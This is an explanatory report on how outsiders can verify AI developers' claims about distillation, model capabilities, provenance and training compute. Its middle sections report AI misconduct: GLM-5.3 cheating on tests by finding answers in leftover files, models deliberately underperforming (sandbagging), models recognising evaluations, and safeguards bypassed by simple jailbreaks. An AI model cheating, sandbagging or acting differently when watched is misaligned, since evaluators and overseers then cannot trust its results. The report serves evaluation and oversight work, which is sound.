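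A government can add bank records and intelligence that no lab has. In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) accused six Chinese developers of large-scale distillation. All but StepFun were also among Anthropic's seven. The agreement is less convincing because the agencies did not explain how much of their evidence came from the labs.

The advisory also contains dates that can't be right. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and it dates R1's release to early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so using it required no false account.

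The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a large number of exchanges doesn't show how much a model improved because of them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

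### What the checks cost honest users

Some honest customers fail the checks. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a developer describes uploading an ID and completing a selfie, then being rejected and unable to use GPT-5 through the API. Under OpenAI's terms, staff can't override a result or give details of a decision, though some applicants can retry or appeal. Anthropic allows several attempts at verification and has an appeal form for people it has banned. If labs also shared lists of banned customers, one lab's mistake could cut a small business off from all of them.

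The US agencies recommend that labs subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. For a customer who is wrongly suspected, this is worse than failing an ID check, because the customer doesn't know it has happened. They may rely on the deliberately degraded answers or blame the model for them, and they have no decision to appeal.

Identity checks reduce users' privacy by linking their names to records of everything they have asked. TechRadar reported in April 2026 that some Claude users were worried about how Anthropic would store and use their data. Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, and never to train models. Even so, a lab can learn a lot from the requests themselves. Anthropic's September report describes a user, probably linked to China's army, who uploaded surveillance footage of one person to what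 the user thought was Moonshot's model.

Botcrawl reports that OpenAI may limit its most permissive cyber models for customers who want it to keep no record of their requests, because it can't see what those customers do. A hospital's security team with good reasons to keep its requests private might then have to choose between that privacy and the best tool for finding flaws in its own systems.

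## Testing what a developer's models can do

Customer logs can show who received a lab's answers, but an outsider has to test the finished model to learn what it can do. The company that wants 4,000 chips says it will train a model of modest ability. Nobody can test that statement as it stands, because the company doesn't say which abilities will be modest.

### Setting up a test

The evaluator and the company first agree on a claim that a test result could contradict. For example, the company might claim that its model, given a known flaw in a widely used program, builds a working attack in fewer than one in ten attempts. The claim should also include the model's version, the tools it can use and the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) it can use per attempt.

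Next the evaluator needs access to the model, and the kind of access determines which claims a test can settle.

| Access | What it can settle | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface, as an ordinary customer | What customers can get from the model today | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| A version without safeguards, on the developer's machines | Abilities that refusals would hide | Whether it is otherwise the same model that customers use |
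| The weights | What the model can do after further training, and sometimes its origin | Whether the developer has a stronger model |
| Internal documents, staff and unreleased models | What the developer knows and hasn't published | Anything the developer keeps from the evaluator |

Developers that publish their weights are the easiest to check. Once Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3, anyone could test the model without the company's permission and train it further to remove its refusals. An outsider needs the lab's help to test a leading American model without its safeguards.

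The evaluator then has to try hard to draw out the model's full ability, with a large budget and repeated attempts, and check whether results are still improving when the budget runs out. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, letting several models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. If its true success rate was 30 per cent, an evaluator who stopped after three attempts would have had about a one-in-three chance (0.7³ = 34 per cent) of seeing no success.

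The tasks should be unpublished, because a developer can train on published ones, deliberately or by accident. Running an unpublished task through the developer's interface also exposes it, since the developer can read the request. An evaluator who expects to test the same developer again should save some tasks for later.

Finally, the evaluator reports how uncertain the result is. NIST, the US standards agency, argues in its guidance that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their analysis. This includes specifying whether the result describes only the tasks in the test or a wider class of tasks they came from. For example, evaluators can learn little about an AI's general hacking ability from a narrow margin of error on ten well-chosen puzzles.

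### Scores that are too good

Contamination means that a model's training data included test questions or close copies of them. Testers can detect it by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty and comparing the model's scores on the two sets. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 school mathematics problems in the style of a popular published set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models scored nearly the same on both sets. Contamination had therefore raised some models' scores, but it didn't explain why the best models did well.

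Developers can also mislead with genuine scores by choosing which ones to publish. In April 2025, Meta advertised that its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on LMArena, a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers. The ranked version was an experimental one tuned for conversation, and the version Meta released to the public ranked far lower. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study published later that month, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the leaderboard before the launch.

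Choosing the best of many versions inflates a score even if the versions are equally good. If 27 identical models each get a score with a random error whose standard deviation is 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. An evaluator should therefore ask how many versions the developer tested, then retest the version on sale, preferably through an account the developer can't recognise.

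A more recent case of selective evidence is GLM-5.3, which Zhipu announced in August 2026. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws, but did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. Zhipu also reported finding 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. That claim is easier to check than a benchmark score, because an outsider can take a random sample and ask the projects' maintainers whether those flaws are real.

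Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu called GLM-5.3 so capable that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. Such a warning also promotes the model, but outside tests have supported much of it. Irregular, a security-testing firm, found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). This was the best result Irregular had found for an openly available model, though it was still behind the leading models.

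Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular also caught the model cheating. A model can cheat by, for example, finding the answer in a file the evaluator forgot to remove. A correct answer found this way proves only that the model is good at finding answers, so evaluators need to read the records of successful attempts as well as count the attempts.

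### Whose model is it?

A company can also overstate its ability by presenting a model as its own work when it has adapted somebody else's. Adapting a model is often lawful, because many developers publish weights for others to build on. But the model's origin matters to an investor who thinks the company can train such a model from scratch, and to a regulator who wants to know where a dangerous ability came from.

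Evidence of a model's origin is sometimes publicly visible. In March 2026 Cursor, an American coding-tool company, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A user noticed Kimi's name in an identifier used by Cursor's software, and Cursor confirmed the origin. Moonshot said the use was authorised.

Without such a slip, a checker has to compare the models themselves. Asking a model who made it is nearly useless, because training text from the internet may include thousands of answers in which ChatGPT introduces itself. Comparing tokenizers, the lists of text fragments that models use to split up words, is somewhat better. But honest developers often reuse a published tokenizer, so a match proves little about the rest of the model.

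The best evidence of whether a developer trained its own model comes from the weights. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, so two such models will have almost no correlation between weights in corresponding positions, even if both learned from the same text. If a developer instead continues training another company's model, most of the weights change only slightly and the correlation stays high. A developer can hide this by reordering the model's internal units, which moves the weights to different positions without changing the model's answers. Testers therefore also look for features that reordering doesn't affect.

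An anonymous group called HonestAGI used one such feature in July 2025 to accuse Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how widely certain weights were spread in each layer of the two models and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two sets of measurements. Huawei denied the accusation and said it had trained the model itself, on its own chips, though it acknowledged using some open-source code. Its engineers replied that the same method gave correlations above 0.8 for other pairs of models.

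If the engineers are right, the score of 0.927 is much weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because models with similar designs may develop similar profiles independently. HonestAGI needed to show how high the correlation gets for many pairs of models known to be unrelated. An anonymous writer claiming to work on the Pangu team later published an account supporting the accusation, but the dispute is unresolved.

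None of these weight comparisons would detect distillation, because a model trained on another's answers has its own weights. Similar answers can raise suspicion. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 (Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026)). Zhipu did not respond to a request for comment. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee concluded that much of China's "apparent progress" rested on capabilities extracted from American models. Even if that is true, a distilled model that can break into a network is as dangerous as one its developer trained unaided. Its origin matters more for predicting whether the developer could do as well after losing access to American models.

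### Scores that are too low

A low score can be harder to interpret than a high one, because a model has many ways to fail a test that it could pass. Suppose an evaluator gives the company's model 30 unpublished hacking tasks and it solves none. If *p* is the true success rate and the tasks are independent, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The highest rate that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of this result satisfies

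(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

The evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true success rate is below about 10 per cent. At a 10 per cent rate, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. As with arms inspections, lowering the upper limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 attempts with no successes.

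The calculation also assumes that the model tried. Suppose the evaluator thought beforehand that there was a 20 per cent chance the model was a capable hacker, and that a capable model would have a 30 per cent chance of failing on purpose. Before the test, the chance of a capable model that hides its ability was 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 per cent. Such a model would fail all 30 tasks, and so would an incapable one, which had a chance of 80 per cent. A capable model that tried would almost certainly have solved something. After 30 failures, the chance that the model is capable is therefore

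6 ÷ (6 + 80) ≈ 7%.

The evaluator needs a different kind of evidence to change this figure. Another 3,000 failures would leave it at 7 per cent, because a model that fails on purpose could fail those tests too.

#### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently if it can tell a test from real use. In a 2025 study, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, researchers showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The human comparison group scored 0.92. Recognising a test makes it easier for a model to cheat, though it doesn't mean the model will.

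Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, "may be more prevalent than we believe". Evaluators can reduce the problem by building test tasks from real work, including its clutter and half-finished files. They can also compare test results with records of the model's work for customers, if the developer will share them. If a model writes excellent attack code for a paying security firm but fails the evaluator's version of the same job, the discrepancy is worth investigating.

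#### Deliberate underperformance

A developer could make a model sandbag by training it to do badly on biology questions unless the prompt contains a password. A model might also sandbag on its own if it learns during training that high scores on dangerous tasks lead to restrictions.

AISI and other researchers tested whether testers could catch a model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Reading the answers didn't help, because the sandbagging models imitated weaker models convincingly. Methods that looked inside the models seemed more promising but were prone to false alarms.

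Further training worked much better. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. This is a minor drawback for an evaluator who mainly wants to know what the model can do. Evaluators should train a model on examples before concluding that it can't do a task. To do this, they need either the weights or a developer who will do the training.

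#### Stronger models in-house

An evaluator can test a developer's models well and still miss the most capable one. On 15 July 2026, the date Anthropic's risk report applies to, the company's most capable model was one it used only internally. The report calls it "Model 2" and describes it as slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Outsiders could have tested every model Anthropic sold without learning that Model 2 existed.

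Developers sometimes disclose the abilities of unreleased models. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI's own rules call for the strongest cyber precautions. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a single high-level instruction. An admission like this is fairly convincing because it brings the developer more scrutiny, although investors also learn from it that the next model will be powerful.

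### The US standards agency's tests of Chinese models

NIST's centre for testing AI models was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the time of these tests and has since been renamed. CAISI's latest assessment of a Chinese model, published on 17 September 2026, covered the cyber abilities of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable model with published weights. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, and their own tests found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without help. Anthropic has an interest in warning about Chinese models, but Irregular and the US government reached similar conclusions, and anyone can download the weights and test the model themselves.

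Fasano and colleagues also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simple techniques bypassed them 64 to 100 per cent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison probably overstates Claude's advantage, since Anthropic knows its own safeguards and has trained against many common attacks.

CAISI's July assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, carried out with AISI, shows how CAISI compares models. The main test was ExploitBench, in which a model must turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for the success rates. CAISI separately reports how many tasks each model carried to each stage of an attack. This is more informative than a single score, because a model that fails only at the last stage may need little improvement to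 succeed.

Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. The evaluators ran the American models with their safeguards off. This was the right choice, because refusals would otherwise have counted as failures and made the gap look smaller. But the evaluators didn't name the American models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

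Converting such gaps into months gives less consistent results. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026, about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that model, released in June, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025 for overall ability and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 of February 2026 for cyber ability. This implies lags of about six and four months respectively. AISI estimated in July that models with published weights were four to seven months behind in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests.

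The Decoder objected to CAISI's DeepSeek result. It said independent measurements showed a roughly constant gap between American and Chinese models, while CAISI's showed a widening one, and suggested that the centre had a political agenda. The suspicion has some basis, since CAISSI, as the centre is now called, says its duties include helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. The choice of benchmarks could also explain the difference. A lag measured in months can also stay the same while the gap in ability grows, because four months of progress at the frontier may bring much larger gains in one year than in another.

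### AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of a harder test than The Last Ones. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way to break in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

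GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a fault in the test equipment stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

The arithmetic for a result of zero also applies to a perfect score. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 12 successes in a row is *p*¹², which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 78 per cent. AISI can therefore be 95 per cent confident that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed on this network at least 78 per cent of the time. The 12 runs are much weaker evidence about other networks, because AISI did them all on the same one.

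The test was also easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The error probably doesn't explain the whole result, since GPT-5.6 Sol may have had the same advantage and still failed every time.

AISI's result suggests that OpenAI had good reason not to rule out the "Critical" level. But AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the result doesn't show whether an ordinary OpenAI customer could break into a company's systems. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. This seems sensible, because criminals may soon get similar models without safeguards.

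GPT-6 Astra scored zero on another test. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model had to attack real software and hardware in challenges that the firm sorted by difficulty.

| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra solved everything in the British government's hardest test but nothing in Irregular's hardest category. The results are compatible because the British test involved breaking into one simulated company, while Irregular's category involved finding new flaws in real products. An evaluator therefore has to specify the exact claim before testing it.

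### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October, three researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July 2026. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The researchers read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report and judged whether the evidence supported the claim. They ran no tests of their own for this review, which they called "relatively lightweight" (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

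Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The conclusion therefore depends on how well anyone has measured the models' abilities. Anthropic argues in its report that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", but acknowledges that they might be stronger than it believes. If a model could hide its abilities, low test scores would not be good evidence that it is harmless.

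Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of the report, but METR could read them in the internal version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, even if every sentence in it was true. METR could tell the public about this problem but couldn't show them the examples, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement of them.

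METR had far more access for its next review, of Anthropic's claims about models that speed up AI research. It saw a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

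### Evaluators who depend on the labs

METR could criticise Anthropic only because Anthropic gave it access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions after Anthropic's comments. This is good evidence about the published review, but it doesn't show whether a lab has ever vetoed a harsher one, because the public would learn of a vetoed review only if somebody leaked it.

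The terms have since improved. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and a place to work. Anthropic gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. For the November review, Anthropic could still redact unpublished information, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether the redacted material mattered to the findings.

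Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, notes that the arrangement raises questions about independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already argued that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who generally may not audit people they have lived with or dated.

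Gyges is right about authority, since METR can't compel Anthropic to do anything. But METR has publicly called part of a host's report far from adequate, so its dependence on hosts hasn't silenced it. That dependence is more likely to affect which questions evaluators ask and which labs they examine. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of AI agents escaping control inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but a company with something to hide could have declined.

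Government evaluators also depend on developers' cooperation. CAISSI works with American developers through voluntary agreements, and AISI needed OpenAI's models without their safeguards. By December, AISI had published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so the results don't show that those models are more dangerous than Anthropic's or Google's. If publishing a frightening result made labs less willing to cooperate, an evaluator would have a reason to soften its next one. Evaluators can make this less likely by agreeing before a test to publish the result whatever it is, and by publishing the terms of access with it.

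### What the law lets outsiders demand

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Under its AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model and report serious incidents. The rental in the running example provides about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly above this threshold, so the company would have these duties if it used the whole rental to train one model and offered that model in the EU.

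Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for such models. It can demand the developer's documents, including test results, and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also require access to the model through an interface or to its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Evaluators appointed this way don't depend on the developer's goodwill, although its engineers will still know much more about the model.

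Other outsiders can demand much less from developers in Europe. A company that builds a product on a developer's model is entitled to information about the model's capabilities and limits, and can complain to the European Commission if the developer breaks the rules. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model. The public gets a summary of the training data, but university researchers have no right to the test results or to a version of the model without safeguards.

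Under California's SB 53, a large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The law doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators, and it doesn't give anyone the right to test a model.

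Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The state keeps these summaries confidential, so a rival or journalist who suspects that a developer has a stronger model in-house has to look for indirect signs, such as how much compute the developer has.

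## Checking how much compute a developer has and what it trained

An outsider who can't test a developer's best model can still estimate how much compute the developer has and how much of it went into training. Compute is easier to check than code or data because chips are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from only a few factories. The amount of compute that developers use to train frontier models has also roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

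### Why compute is only a rough guide to ability

Models generally get better when developers train them with more compute, but each improvement takes more compute than the last. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that a model's error falls at best logarithmically as compute grows. An estimate of training compute that is off by a factor of two may therefore not matter much. Shavit also warns that nobody could yet reliably predict from such trends which abilities a model would have.

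Better algorithms weaken the link between compute and ability. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours to train. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million hours on better chips and performed about as well or worse, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text. Most of the difference in chip-hours comes from DeepSeek's "mixture of experts" design, which uses only a small part of the model for each token, whereas Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters.

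Distillation weakens the link further, because the computing that went into the teacher model doesn't appear in the student's total. DeepSeek used its own R1 models to teach V3 to reason, in a final stage of training that took only 5,000 chip-hours. A developer that distils a rival's model benefits from computing that the rival paid for.

A low compute figure is therefore poor evidence that a model is weak. Training DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of the compute threshold for the European Union's rules and a thirtieth of California's, yet DeepSeek reported that the model performed comparably to the leading closed models of its time. The company that wants 4,000 chips for ninety days would get 8.64 million chip-hours, enough to train DeepSeek-V3 three times. If the company plans a model of modest ability, the provider should ask why it needs so many chips.

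### Checking DeepSeek-V3's figures

DeepSeek (2024) published enough about V3's training for an outsider to check whether the figures fit together. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion of them for any one token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The total is therefore about

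6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

The reported 2.788 million chip-hours are about 10 billion chip-seconds, so each chip performed on average

3.3 × 10^24 ÷ 10^10 ≈ 330 trillion operations a second.

DeepSeek said it used the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections. The H800 can perform at most about 990 trillion 16-bit or 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and V3's training mixed 8-bit with more precise arithmetic. A rate of 330 trillion operations a second is 33 per cent of the 16-bit limit and 17 per cent of the 8-bit limit, which is plausible for a well-run job.

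This check could have exposed a false claim. If V3 had used all 671 billion parameters for every token, the same chip-hours would imply that each chip did almost 6,000 trillion operations a second, three times what it can do. But a developer can do the same arithmetic before it publishes and choose false numbers that pass, and outsiders can confirm only some of the numbers.

| DeepSeek's figure | Can an outsider check it? |
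|---|---|
| 37 billion active parameters | Yes, from the published model |
| 14.8 trillion tokens | No |
| 2.788 million chip-hours | Only that the number is physically possible |
| 2,048 chips in the cluster | Only that so many chips could do the work in the reported time |
| $5.576 million | It is the chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 |

The calculation also gives only a minimum number of chip-hours. At the chip's full 8-bit speed, the run would have taken about 460,000 chip-hours, so DeepSeek could not honestly have claimed fewer. The calculation doesn't rule out a true figure of five million, which would only mean that the engineers used their chips less efficiently than they said.

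Even if DeepSeek's figures are all correct, they describe only one training run. DeepSeek states that the $5.6 million cost excludes earlier research and experiments, which is easy to miss when someone quotes it as the price of building a frontier model. The company used 2,048 chips for this run but may have owned many more. The totals also don't show where the 14.8 trillion tokens came from, or whether they included answers from other labs' models.

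### Later evidence about DeepSeek's chips

Nvidia's records give some support to DeepSeek's account of its efficiency. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that the House Select Committee's chairman quoted the records in his January letter about Nvidia's help to DeepSeek. According to the records, DeepSeek's R1 resulted from "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware" for the H800. Nvidia could judge this, but it also had an interest in showing how well its chips performed.

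The dispute then moved to DeepSeek's next model. In December 2025 The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing it on smuggled Blackwells, newer Nvidia chips that the United States bars from China. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarises the alleged route: data centres in other countries installed the chips, companies that develop server equipment inspected them, and somebody then dismantled them and shipped them to China. If this is true, the inspections were honest and accurate, but their findings were out of date within a few weeks.

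A senior US official made a similar accusation in February 2026 and said the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that the official declined to say how the government knew, but predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American chips before releasing the model. Deccan Herald reports that the official also said the model had probably relied on distillation.

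In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* supported its claim with evidence outsiders can check. A model starts training with random weights, which a chip generates from a starting number called a seed. The chip divides this job among its processor cores, so the same seed produces a different arrangement of weights on a chip with 148 cores than on one with 152. Training changes the weights but leaves faint traces of their starting values. The researchers searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduced these traces.

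They found that DeepSeek-V3 matched Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800, while both V4 models from April 2026 matched Blackwell. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The matches were also far too strong to be chance. Chance alone should produce a best match of about 8 standard deviations in such a search, but the strongest evidence for each of the six Chinese models that matched Blackwell ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations.

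This is strong evidence of the kind of chip that generated V4's starting weights, but weaker evidence of where DeepSeek trained it. A developer could generate the starting weights on one machine and train on others, although it would have little reason to. The fingerprint also doesn't show where the chips were, and until November 2026 a Chinese company could usually rent Blackwells abroad legally. Public evidence that the chips were in China still comes from unnamed people. For V3, the fingerprint can't distinguish the H800 from the more tightly controlled H100, so it doesn't fully confirm DeepSeek's account.

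### Estimating a developer's chips from outside

To estimate how many chips a developer has, investigators often start with electricity use. If a data centre draws 100 megawatts and each chip needs between 1.4 and 2 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, the site holds between 50,000 and about 71,000 chips. The range widens if the investigator doesn't know which generation of chip the site uses, or whether some of the power runs ordinary servers.

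If the operator won't disclose its power use, engineers can estimate the most the site could use from the capacity of the substations and rows of cooling units visible in satellite images. Actual use may be lower, since a half-empty building may look the same from above as a full one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats such images as a supplement to better evidence.

Shipment records give another estimate, but it depends heavily on the assumed price per chip. The Wall Street Journal reported that about 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance's use in Malaysia would cost more than $2.5 billion, or roughly $70,000 each. An investigator who saw only the $2.5 billion and assumed $50,000 per chip would count 50,000 chips, almost 40 per cent too many. The records may also omit smuggled chips.

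A fourth method estimates from a finished model how many chips were used to train it. Unemployment Labs multiplied each model's active parameters by its training tokens and by six, then assumed that the chips ran at 35 per cent of their maximum speed for two to three months. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this gives a best estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, with a range of 750 to 6,000. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. This agreement is encouraging but partly circular, because the V3 estimate also relies on DeepSeek's own token count.

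An eightfold range is still narrow enough to show that V4-Pro needed a data centre rather than a few smuggled servers, but too wide to help a regulator decide whether a developer was just above or just below a legal threshold. The estimate also covers only the chips that trained one model, while electricity and shipments give a rough total for all the developer's chips. If a site seems to hold 50,000 chips and the models its owner has announced needed 2,500, somebody should ask what the rest are used for.

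States that want more certainty could track chips from the factory. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find, and a single training run could be split among several of them. By Shavit's count, fewer than two dozen facilities in the world could make chips at the 14-nanometre level or better in 2023.

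### Training transcripts

An estimate can show that a developer could have trained a large model. To find out what it did train, an inspector needs records that the developer can't easily invent afterwards. Shavit proposed a six-step system for this that uses hashes. A hash is a short code that a standard formula computes from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file.

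1. At random moments, built-in software on each chip pauses the work and records a hash of the weights in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, with its settings, the training data in order, and copies of the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints.
3. An inspector chooses chips at random from a register of everything the developer owns, reads their stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering.
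4. For each hash, the developer has to produce a transcript that leads to those weights.
5. The inspector picks a few stretches between checkpoints, repeats the training for those stretches and compares the results with the next checkpoint.
6. If the results match, the inspector uses the transcript to see how much computing the run took and what data it used.

The fifth step saves the inspector from repeating the whole run. Suppose DeepSeek had kept 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints for V3 and had faked 5 per cent of the stretches between them. An inspector who repeated 60 stretches at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of including a fake one. This would take 6 per cent of the original computing, about 167,000 chip-hours, or $335,000 at the price DeepSeek assumed. The inspector could also search the training data for other labs' answers. Finding them would be much better evidence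 of distillation than a resemblance between two models.

The number of chips to inspect depends on the size of the training run and how many chips it could be hidden among. Shavit calculated how many chips an inspector would have to sample each year for a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run within a month of its end, if each chip records a hash about every ten days.

| Operations in the run | Owner has 1,000 chips | Owner has 100,000 chips | Owner has 10 million chips |
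|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 (Google's PaLM) | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |

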